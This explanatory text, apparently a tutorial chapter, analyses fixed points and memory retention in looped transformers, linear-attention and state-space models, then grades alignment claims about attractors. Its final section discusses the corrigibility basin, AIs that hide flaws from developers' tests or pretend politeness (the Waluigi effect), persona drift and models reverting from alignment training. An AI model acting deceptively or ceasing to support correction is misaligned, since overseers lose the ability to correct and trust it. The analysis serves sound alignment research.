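The equation h* = F(h*, e) does not specify the correct answer, so whether a loop settles on that answer depends on training. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, show that a loop can fail to do so. They studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small looped model that solves 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its average error over many puzzles fell smoothly from pass to pass. But on individual puzzles, the error typically stayed flat for many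 passes before suddenly dropping to zero, or never reached zero. In some failures, the state converged to a fixed point with a wrong answer.

For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started HRM from many states in a plane that contained both a correct and an incorrect fixed point. The state moved first to whichever was nearer. The model found the solution in one or two passes if it started near the correct point, but if it started near the incorrect one, it stayed there for many passes and sometimes never left. This is direct evidence of competing regions of attraction, although the plane shows only a small part of the state space. The incorrect answer was also a local minimum in the number of repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes, so that number had to rise before it could fall further. Ren and Liu caution that this does not prove that HRM minimises it.

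The model could also find a correct answer and then abandon it. On very easy puzzles, missing only one row or one cell, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this problem, but accuracy on the hard set rose only to 59.9%. Accuracy rose to 73.2% when the original model was instead given several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and the answer was chosen by majority vote. Failing to stay at the correct answer was thus a smaller problem than failing to reach it.

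Convergence is still useful as a stopping rule. The models in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) stop when the state no longer changes, so they use more passes on harder tasks. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) adds a restriction that keeps every state at length 1. This prevents the stream from growing without limit, but the state could still follow an orbit or settle on a wrong answer.

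When the task has explicit rules, the user can also check the answer against them. In *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026), the loop's state consists of probabilities for the possible answers, so the user can read a Sudoku grid from it at any pass and look for broken rules without knowing the solution. On a few puzzles the loop settled on a stable but wrong grid, and the paper proposes restarting it and keeping the result that breaks the fewest rules. Without such rules, the user can still check whether different starting states lead to the same answer, but a path-independent model will pass this check even when its answer is wrong.

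## Reading the recurrent state of linear attention and state-space models

Linear attention and state-space models update a memory of constant size once per token, as recurrent networks do, whereas a looped transformer updates its state once per pass over a fixed prompt. They are therefore the current language models most similar to the sentiment networks, and the analyst can again ask what information from earlier words remains in their memory.

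### From attention to a recurrence

Softmax attention compares the current query with every stored key through exp(q·k). Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced this with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function that makes every entry positive. If q and k now stand for the vectors after φ, the output at token t is

oₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼᵀqₜ) / Σⱼ kⱼᵀqₜ

The query no longer sits inside an exponential, so it can move outside the sum. The numerator becomes (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)qₜ, and the model can build the matrix in parentheses one token at a time:

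Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ

The denominator requires only a running sum of the keys, zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + kₜ. Several later designs normalise the output differently and drop z.

The state S is a memory that maps keys to values. Suppose the model stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1). Then S = [3 5], and the query (1, 0) retrieves 3. If a third token adds the value 10 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8), S becomes [9 13] and the same query returns 9 instead of 3. S stays the same size however long the text is, but values stored under overlapping keys interfere with each other.

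Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* that ordinary softmax attention would need an infinitely large memory S, because the Taylor series of the exponential has infinitely many terms and each term needs its own entries in S.

### Gates and the delta rule

Plain linear attention never removes anything. Later designs multiply the old memory by a transition matrix A before adding the new entry:

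Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + new entry

| Design | Transition matrix Aₜ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | All 1 |
| Mamba-2 | αₜI | αₜ, between 0 and 1 |
| Gated linear attention (GLA), Mamba | Diagonal | The diagonal entries, between 0 and 1 |
| DeltaNet | I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ | 1 − βₜ along kₜ, 1 in all other directions |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | αₜ(1 − βₜ) and αₜ |

The model computes the gates α and β from the current token. The table assumes keys of length 1. Mamba belongs to the state-space models, a family that grew out of continuous-time linear systems. Each of its channels has a factor exp(−Δₜa), where a is a learned positive number and Δₜ depends on the token.

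DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which corrects the memory instead of just adding to it. It reads out what the memory currently returns for the new key, and writes only the difference from the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Multiplying this out gives the matrix in the table. In the example, S = [3 5] returns 5.8 for the key (0.6, 0.8). With β = 1, the rule writes the missing 4.2, and S becomes [5.52 8.36]. The new key now returns exactly 10, and the query (1, 0) returns 5.52 instead of 9, so the write distorts the old entry less.

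### Exact Jacobians and retention

Given the inputs to a layer, the update is linear in S. The transition matrix is therefore the exact Jacobian at every state, and the analyst does not need a fixed point or a small disturbance. If an experimenter adds a matrix D to the memory, what remains of it after n more tokens is

D Aₜ₊₁Aₜ₊₂ ⋯ Aₜ₊ₙ

This also holds inside a deep model, as long as the text stays the same. A layer's inputs come from the layers below it, so changing its memory cannot alter its own later gates, though it can alter the gates of the layers above, which respond nonlinearly.

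When a channel multiplies its contents by α at every token, its half-life is ln 2/|ln α|:

| Factor α | Half-life in tokens | Share left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | Almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 84% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 98% |

The Yelp LSTM's slowest modes, with time constants of about 1,000 and 100 tokens, correspond to decay factors of 0.999 and 0.99 per token. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) calls the full set of these factors the decay spectrum and treats it as the limit on how far back a constant-size memory can reach. Rounding can distort measurements of the spectrum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 0.999 rounds to 1, which would mean that the channel never forgets.

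With input-dependent gates, the product of the factors over all tokens determines how much of a channel's earlier contents remains. If the factor is 0.999 for 99 tokens and 0.1 for one, about 9% remains. Using the average factor of 0.99 for all 100 tokens would give 37%, which is too high. Averaging the logarithms of the factors instead gives the correct 9%.

Even a value that stays in S indefinitely has no effect if no later query points towards its key.

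### Fixed points under a changing input

When the same token repeats and the layer has a single factor α below 1, the only fixed point is

S* = vkᵀ/(1 − α)

and every starting state converges to it. The one-unit network tanh(2h) could store a bit because it had two stable fixed points under the same input. A linear layer with all its factors below 1 cannot do this.

When one token repeats in a stack of such layers, the first layer and its output settle. The second layer then receives a nearly constant input and settles too, and so on up the stack. A search with a repeated token should therefore still find one fixed point for each token, even though the gates and the layers above make the model's response to varied text highly nonlinear.

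That fixed point may be a poor guide to normal operation. Each token moves the memory a fraction 1 − α of the way to that token's fixed point. If α is 0.99, the memory covers 1% of the distance before the next token changes the fixed point. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes the opposite case in a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier whose input changes at every internal step. One step typically reduced the distance to the current fixed point to about 11% of its previous value, so the state followed the moving fixed point one step behind. Fixed points are therefore a good guide to a system that forgets this quickly, but not to a layer with a long memory.

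DeltaNet behaves differently under a repeated token, because its transition matrix changes the memory only along the direction of the current key. The memory approaches a state with Sk = v, and everything stored under keys perpendicular to k stays. Every memory that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, and together they form a continuous attractor. This attractor does not persist when the token changes. If β = 1 and the text alternates between two tokens whose keys are 45 degrees apart, each token's matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 in the plane of the two keys, but the product of the two matrices has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0 there. The old contents of that plane therefore at least halve with each pair of tokens after the first.

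### Where a line attractor could exist

A sentiment total requires one channel of the form

hₜ = α(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

with α = 1 and b = 0 for neutral words, and b positive or negative for words that express sentiment. Under a neutral word, every value of h is then a fixed point. If the other channels have factors below 1, disturbances in them die out, and the result is a line attractor like the LSTM's.

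Mamba's design makes this easy to approximate. As Sieber and colleagues emphasise, a single parameter, Δ, controls both how much of the old state a channel keeps and how much it writes. When Δ is close to 0, the factor exp(−Δa) is close to 1 and the write is close to 0, so the layer skips the word. The factor never exactly reaches 1, because Δ is always positive.

A word that matters needs a larger Δ, which also erases more of the running total. With Δ = 0.1, each such word removes about 10% of the total if a = 1, but only 0.1% if a = 0.01. A Mamba layer that keeps a sentiment count should therefore use channels with a small a, which an analyst can check from the weights. The analyst can then record the decay factors on neutral words, add a known amount to the channel early in a review, and test whether the classification shifts as expected from the amount that survives.

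### Parity and negative eigenvalues

Some tasks require the memory to change sign or rotate instead of fading. The simplest is parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a solution with one number:

hₜ = −hₜ₋₁ + 1 after a 1, and hₜ = hₜ₋₁ after a 0

With a factor of −1 and a starting state of 0, a run of 1s produces the states 1, 0, 1, 0. If the factor is 0.5 instead, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and in 32-bit arithmetic they reach 2 after 25 steps and stay there. The state is then the same for odd and even counts.

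Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn proved in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that diagonal models without negative factors cannot solve parity at every length. Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to non-diagonal matrices such as DeltaNet's. They showed that to solve parity at every length with finite precision and any constant number of layers, a model needs at least one transition matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. Counting modulo 3 requires a complex eigenvalue, either in a single matrix or in a product of several. A product of two DeltaNet-style matrices can have one if the matrices are allowed to be reflections, because reflecting across two lines 60 degrees apart produces a rotation of 120 degrees.

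The remedy is to widen the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] by replacing α with 2α − 1 or β with 2β. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, where 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
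| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The change did not destabilise training. In DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, it improved predictions on code and mathematics and left general language modelling about the same.

A linear memory that tracks a state this way does not correct errors, because an eigenvalue of size 1 preserves them along with the stored bit. If noise moves h from 0 to 0.1, a run of 1s gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, and the error never shrinks. In the tanh(2h) network, by contrast, a disturbed state returns to the nearest stable point. With a linear layer, this correction has to come from the nonlinear functions applied to its output.

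### Whether the state is an illusion

Merrill and colleagues studied the harder problem of tracking shuffles of five objects. They proved that S4, an earlier state-space model with a constant transition matrix, and Mamba are in TC⁰, as transformers are, and so face the same limit on long shuffles. This is because shallow circuits can compute the powers of a constant matrix and multiply long sequences of diagonal matrices entry by entry.

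In their experiments, a single-layer recurrent network learned to combine even rearrangements of five objects at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. They also needed more layers for a second group of the same size whose word problem is in TC⁰, so some of the difficulty may come from learning. Parity is also in TC⁰, so the failures in the table above come from a separate restriction, the sign of the eigenvalues.

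The "illusion" in the paper's title concerns what these models can compute. Their state is still real for fixed-point analysis, because it is complete and has a constant size.

Merrill and colleagues removed the limit by making the whole transition matrix a function of the input. A single such layer learned the task, but a full matrix requires a lot of computation. Much of the later work is on matrices that require less computation but still mix channels. DeltaNet with the wider range can represent a swap of two objects as a single reflection, and one layer learned S₅ completely when every move was a swap or left the order unchanged. With arbitrary moves, which can require four swaps each, every model failed before 30 moves.

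DeltaProduct (2025) addresses this by multiplying several such matrices per token, though each additional matrix adds computation. *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025) obtains a dense transition by repeating a Mamba update for each token until it converges. The title refers to the fixed point of this inner loop, not to a fixed point of the update from one token to the next. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million chess games for comparing designs, and the moves in each game determine the exact board. Some games consist of random legal moves, so a model cannot succeed on them by learning how people usually play.

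### What studies of trained memories have measured

Most available measurements concern how long trained models retain information. Searches for fixed points in the memory of a trained state-space language model seem to be rare.

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the largest Lyapunov exponent, here measured per token instead of per layer, is never positive in a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer. For a constant factor of 0.999, the exponent is ln 0.999, or about −0.001, which gives the same information as the half-life. The result holds even for an untrained Mamba because the design prevents any factor from exceeding 1. It does not establish convergence, since a running total with a factor of 1 has an exponent of 0 and keeps every disturbance. It also does not cover generation, where a small change can alter the next token.

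Halloran and colleagues also compared models' accuracy in full and reduced precision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In the two 16-bit formats, Mamba's accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points, and that of similar transformers by 0.13 and 0.41. These results support the practical claim that rounding errors do not accumulate badly in Mamba, but they do not measure its memory directly.

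In *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) measured the factors in six trained architectures. On tasks that required long memory, including classifying IMDb reviews character by character, the successful models had many factors near 1, at least in the first layer. On recall tasks, where most of the input is irrelevant, more factors were near 0. Most of S4's factors started between 0.5 and 1, and training concentrated them sharply around 1.

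By their theorem, an earlier token's influence depends on a product of factors, but their histograms show individual factors. The 0.1 in the earlier example would be one entry in a hundred, yet it removes most of the memory. The IMDb result is therefore compatible with a line attractor but does not show one. Showing one would require checking that the factors stay near 1 specifically on neutral words.

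*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) uses products. The model's memory has 15 identically designed heads. After training, six heads kept information for 1 to 3 tokens and nine for 5 to 322, measured as the time until only 1/e of it remained. The slowest head's half-life is thus about 223 tokens. This split between fast and slow heads resembles the fast modifier modes and slow sentiment mode in the GRU, although the measurement does not show what any head stores.

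Long retention does not guarantee good recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained language models of about 340 million parameters and tested them on rare word pairs that had already appeared in the text. Kimi Delta Attention, which combines gates with the delta rule, had a loss 0.07 nats higher than softmax attention when the pair had appeared within the last 511 tokens, and 0.33 nats higher when it had appeared earlier.

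The size of the memory was probably not the main obstacle. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer directly on recall, with a memory the same size as that of one language-model layer, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 associations. Repeating sentences during the last fifth of language-model training, and giving more weight to predictions that need distant context, closed the long-distance gap but made general prediction slightly worse. An analyst who finds information missing from a memory therefore cannot conclude that the architecture was unable to keep it.

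To find out what a memory contains and whether the model uses it, an experimenter can train classifiers to read S, or can replace S with the state from another text, as Li, Guo and Andreas did with a transformer's internal vectors. After a replacement in one layer, the transition matrices give exactly how much of the difference between the two states should remain at each later token. If the replacement stops affecting the output while much of that difference remains, later queries are probably not reading it.

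*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) models how token vectors move from layer to layer, so the attraction in its title happens over depth, not in the recurrent state.

### Hybrid models

Many recent designs combine recurrent layers with fewer full attention layers, which improves recall. Jamba, released by AI21 in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Two models from 2025 have one attention layer for every three recurrent layers. Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention in its recurrent layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet.

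In such a model, the complete state also includes the attention layers' key-value cache, which keeps growing, so the state has no fixed point. A short half-life in the recurrent layers does not limit what the model can remember, because an attention layer can still retrieve an early word from its cache after a recurrent channel has lost 99% of that word's contribution.

In models that mix recurrent layers with attention, the analysis still holds for the memories of recurrent layers below the first attention layer, because their inputs depend only on the text and on one another. In recurrent layers above it, attention lets the gates and new entries depend on any earlier token. The update is still linear in S, but a steady total in S may be a copy of something that attention recomputes at each token. *Symmetry in Time (2026)*, a study of linear recurrent memory, leaves open whether such memories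 remain readable in large mixed models.

An experimenter can test which store a hybrid model relies on by taking two reviews of the same length but opposite sentiment and swapping their recurrent memories, their key-value caches, or both, just before the last few words. If swapping the recurrent memories alone reverses the classification, an explanation based on those memories is justified for this task. If only the cache swap reverses it, the model is using attention to retrieve earlier words. If the classification reverses only when both are swapped, the two stores hold overlapping information, and a line attractor found in the recurrent layers would explain only part of how the model reaches its answer.

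## Checking claims about attractors and basins in alignment arguments

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, use "attractor" and "basin" for much more than the states of a network. The words may refer to any of these systems:

| System | State | One step |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Residual stream at every position | One layer |
| A conversation | All the text so far | One turn |
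| Training | The weights and the optimiser's stored values | One weight update |
| Successive versions of an AI | The current AI, its developers and their methods | One redesign |
| A society | Its people, institutions and technology | No natural unit |

An attractor in one system is not by itself evidence of an attractor in another. A model's weights stay constant during a conversation, so the conversation can settle into a loop whether or not training converged. Training can also converge on weights that produce text that never settles.

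### Six questions and three grades

A reader can check a claim by asking:

1. **What is the state?** It has to be complete, not just a summary.
2. **What is the update?** Someone should be able to say what changes the state, and whether the same rule applies at each step.
3. **What stays constant?** In a conversation this might be the system prompt, and in training the data.
4. **What did anyone disturb?** A state that stops changing may simply have nothing pushing it.
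5. **How large is the basin?** The answer depends on the starting states and on the measure of distance.
6. **What result would refute the claim?** If every failure counts as having started outside the basin, no result can.

A claim is *measured* if experimenters disturbed the state and recorded whether it returned. It is *modelled* if an explicit update rule has the attractor but nobody has shown that the real system follows that rule. It is *metaphorical* if nobody has specified an update rule. Parts of one claim can have different grades. For the concept attractors discussed earlier, the clusters of prompts were observed, but the contraction towards them comes from a fitted model.

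### The corrigibility basin

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of it. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible.

Christiano's argument concerns AIs that help design their successors. An agent usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if those are a distorted version of its overseer's, the distortion persists. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Many different starting preferences therefore converge. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

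He thinks the basin is easy to enter because an AI needs no detailed model of human values to predict that people dislike being misled. But the AI must care about what its overseer wants now. If it accepts correction only as a means to its own long-term goals, a slight difference in values could turn it into an adversary.

A simple equation expresses the implied update:

eₙ₊₁ = c·eₙ + d

Here eₙ is the gap between version n's preferences and the overseer's, c is the share of the gap that survives a redesign, and d is the new error that each redesign adds. For an ordinary agent, c is 1 and the gap grows by d with each redesign. If c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275, and levels off at 0.2. The edge of the basin is the gap at which the AI stops supporting correction. Christiano gives no such equation and describes his argument as "not at all formal". He also accepts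 that some small changes to an AI would take it out of the ravine, so developers would have to make them unlikely.

*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms doubts that corrigibility would emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences, but argues for a similar basin around corrigibility. Unlike most goals, corrigibility gives an AI no reason to protect its goal from change, so an almost corrigible AI should help its creators make it fully corrigible.

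In this version the creators carry out the changes, so c depends on which flaws they can find and fix. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) objects that the creators will soon run out of flaws they can see. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake. The shipbuilders can fix every leak that appears, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The creators likewise test an AI while it has little control over its situation and has not yet thought much about how to improve itself. When they train away a bad behaviour, they may not know whether they removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test.

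Dividing the gap into a visible part v and a hidden part h shows why this matters:

vₙ₊₁ = 0.5vₙ + 0.05 and hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + 0.05

Starting from zero, the visible part levels off at 0.1, so the developers' measurements seem to show convergence, but the hidden part reaches 1 after 20 versions. Hidden flaws can be dangerous even if they don't accumulate, because a change in the AI's circumstances could expose one that was there from the start.

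Commenters on Gillen's post offer two replies. The first is that an AI could notice a problem as it begins to appear and warn its developers while it is still motivated to. Gillen agrees that this can happen but expects most such changes of mind to be too quick for a warning. The second is that more capable AIs can do more of the checking themselves, so human ability need not limit the process. The commenter who makes this argument acknowledges that this helps only if the AI's help is trustworthy enough for errors to shrink overall.

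Gillen is nearly certain that corrigibility would not survive the change in conditions. He reached this estimate by imagining flaws that tests would miss, which he admits could exaggerate the risk. He reports some success in persuading Harms, but neither his estimate nor Christiano's optimism is a measurement.

Accepting correction is also different from becoming more corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a method for modifying nearly any goal so that it allows updates through designated channels. This could remove an AI's reason to resist its developers. But whether the next version is better depends on which updates the developers choose, so accepting correction makes it possible for c to be below 1 but doesn't ensure it.

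The size of the basin also depends on how one measures distance. Two AIs can behave almost identically but have very different weights. An AI that behaves almost ideally may therefore still need large changes from its developers to reach the ideal, and changes that large could have any result.

The corrigibility basin is a metaphor with a plausible mechanism. To test whether such a basin exists, researchers could have small models write the training data for their successors over many generations. They would insert a known flaw into one generation and compare its descendants with those of an unaltered model. In some runs, the flaw would be one that the developers' tests cannot detect. If the difference between the two sets of descendants persisted or grew, the claim that there is a basin would fail for these models.

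### The Waluigi argument

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) names two kinds of character that a chatbot might play after Luigi, a hero in Nintendo's video games, and Waluigi, his villainous counterpart. The post treats a language model as a simulator that mixes all the characters consistent with the text so far. A description of a polite assistant fits both a luigi, who really is polite, and a waluigi, who is pretending.

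Nardo gives three reasons to expect waluigis. Texts that state a rule often describe someone breaking it. Stories with a hero usually have a villain. And once a prompt has specified a character's traits, reversing them takes little extra information.

Nardo conjectures that waluigis are attractors because a single rude reply permanently removes the luigi, who would never be rude, from the mixture. A polite reply fits both characters, so it never removes the waluigi. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and did not become friendly again.

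Commenters pointed out that polite replies do make a waluigi less probable. Suppose the two characters are equally likely at first, the luigi always writes A, and the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability. Each A doubles the odds of the luigi, and the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%. Other commenters replied that a model with limited memory cannot accumulate this evidence forever. If its context holds only the last ten letters, the probability of a waluigi never falls below 1/1,025, so a B will eventually appear.

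But limited memory also lets the model switch back. After a B, the model writes A or B with equal probability, and ten As in a row push the B out of its memory. On average, the switch to the waluigi takes 2,050 letters and the switch back takes 2,046. The waluigi becomes permanent only if it writes nothing but B after revealing itself. One commenter assumes this, but it conflicts with Nardo's description of rude people as "sometimes rude and sometimes polite". In the comments, Nardo accepted that the switch is not inevitable and that "attractor" may be the wrong word.

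The Bing conversations are weak evidence that the chatbot's bad behavior was permanent. People collected them because the chatbot behaved badly, and a short conversation leaves little time for it to recover. If it had a 5% chance of recovering at each turn, about 60% of conversations would still show no recovery within ten turns.

### Evidence on persona drift and recovery

Later studies measured how models move away from a persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models as they played up to 275 roles, and compared the average with the activations during the models' default behaviour. The difference gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which a model's state can move towards or away from its usual persona. Movement away predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. Models often moved away when users were emotionally vulnerable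 or asked them to reflect on their own processes, but stayed near their default during coding and other bounded tasks.

The far end of the axis is only partly the opposite of the Assistant. Its associated traits include "subversive", but its roles include bards, ghosts and hermits, and pushing a model far in that direction often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Lu and colleagues stabilised behaviour by keeping activations within a normal range. Because this intervention holds the activations there, it does not test whether they would return on their own.

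Other results contradict the proposed direction of change. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues (2024) in which models gradually forgot users' instructions and returned to their default responses. A model told to play a villain would then become better behaved. *PsyPlay* (2025) tested role-play with GPT-3.5. As dialogues grew longer, characters with positive personalities became more recognisable, while those with negative personalities tended to lose their assigned traits under their partners' influence. This is the opposite of the Waluigi asymmetry, although the result comes from one old model and from roles that the researchers assigned openly.

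Drift is also at least partly reversible. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long coding sessions. Drift varied greatly between models, and shortening the context did not reliably undo it. A single message re-establishing the assistant's role largely restored the intended style, with improvement in all 23 models. The main comparison used a transcript produced by another model, so it does not establish how all 23 would drift in their own sessions. Because the recovery followed an added message, it shows that the drifted state was not permanent, but not that models recover unaided.

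An agent may recover its usual conversational style without recovering its persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent with the persona "Paul" that began to refer to Paul as someone else after an ordinary greeting. It apparently resumed the role when the user contradicted it. The study therefore tests recovery of the persona and recovery of style separately.

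*Drift No More?* (2025) comes closest to a dynamical model. It measures the divergence D between a model and a reference at each turn, and proposes

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is a systematic tendency, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of reminders. In its experiments, D fluctuated around a limited level instead of growing steadily. For example, if g(D) = 0.1 − 0.5D and there is no noise, D settles at 0.2. A reminder worth 0.05 at every turn lowers this to 0.1, but after a single reminder D goes back to 0.2. However, D is only a summary of the conversation. It could stay at 0.2 while the model moved through several different personas.

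The mechanism behind the Waluigi argument is modelled, and the evidence counts against a general tendency to switch permanently. One could test this directly by inserting one hostile reply into friendly conversations and one friendly reply into hostile ones, then measuring how often conversations switch in each direction. If 1% of friendly conversations turned hostile per turn and 5% of hostile ones turned friendly, about a sixth would be hostile in the long run. Nardo's claim requires the rate of switching from hostile to friendly to be close to zero.

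### Basins in weight space

In training, "basin" usually means a region of weights around a minimum of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Gradient descent applies the update

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ is the vector of weights, L the loss and η now the step size. At a minimum, the gradient ∇L is zero, so the minimum is a fixed point. The Jacobian there is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a direction with curvature k, the eigenvalue is 1 − ηk.

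A flat minimum has low curvature, so a disturbance hardly raises the loss, but training also does little to remove it. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 10 gives an eigenvalue of 0, so one step removes a small disturbance. A curvature of 0.01 gives an eigenvalue of 0.999, so the disturbance takes about 1,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. In a completely flat direction, it never shrinks, as on a line attractor.

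Flatness is also weak evidence about behaviour outside the training data. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is zero in every training example. The loss is flat in w₂, but changing w₂ can produce any output when x₂ is not zero. Weights that give identical outputs can also differ in flatness. If a model multiplies its input by ab, setting (a, b) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same outputs. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the largest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

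The weights don't change after training stops, so a basin in weight space cannot pull a conversation back to good behaviour. Further training on different data changes the loss, so the old minimum may no longer be a fixed point.

We therefore need experiments to find out whether a trained disposition returns. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues trained models on desirable examples and then on undesirable ones. Performance fell rapidly until it approached that of the original pretrained model, then fell much more slowly. They call this tendency to revert elasticity, and found that it was stronger in larger models. The undesirable examples pushed the models in that direction, so the models did not revert on their own. The slowdown near pretrained performance is better evidence that the pretrained behaviour is special, because a constant push alone would not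 explain it. Any pull would be towards the behaviour the models had before alignment training.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on examples with narrow faults, such as insecure code. Training on a few hundred benign examples was enough to restore good behaviour. The misalignment therefore took little training to reverse, but here too the new examples determined the direction of the change.

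In a stronger test, experimenters would alter a model's disposition by several different amounts, continue training on text unrelated to it, and compare the resulting behaviour with that of an unaltered model trained on the same text. If the altered models returned to the original disposition after both small and large changes, that disposition would be a measured attractor of that training process.

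### What loose use offers and what it costs

People can use loose language to identify a regularity before anyone has a model of it. The term "spiritual bliss attractor" named a pattern common to many conversations between copies of Claude. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* then proposed that each turn increases some property of the conversation until it reaches a maximum, and suggested four candidates, including simplicity and self-reference. Researchers could score these turn by turn. Christiano's basin similarly raises the question of whether an AI's errors shrink when it helps design its successor, and small models could help answer it.

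The mathematical term may lead readers to accept properties that the evidence doesn't support, such as inevitability. Nardo argues from the attractor conjecture that a long enough conversation will end with a waluigi, and concludes that if the theory is right, training on human ratings is "irreparably inadequate" for alignment. The toy model with limited memory doesn't show that the switch is permanent or justify a conclusion about every method that trains on human ratings.

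Another claim is that a sharp boundary makes small errors harmless. Christiano writes that the basin allows us to treat failures as discrete events instead of worrying about slight perturbations. In the equation for successive AIs, the gap levels off at d/(1 − c), where d is the error in each redesign. With d = 0.1, the gap levels off at 0.2 if c = 0.5, but at 1 if c = 0.9. If the AI stops supporting correction at a gap of 0.8, this error is harmless when c = 0.5 but eventually takes the AI out of the basin when c = 0.9.

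Authors can avoid these implications by describing the pattern directly. For example, they can report the observation that "one message largely restored the assistant's style" or propose the hypothesis that "a corrigible AI may help its developers to correct its successor". Calling either pattern an attractor adds a claim about what happens after a disturbance, which the author should support with a test or label as a conjecture.
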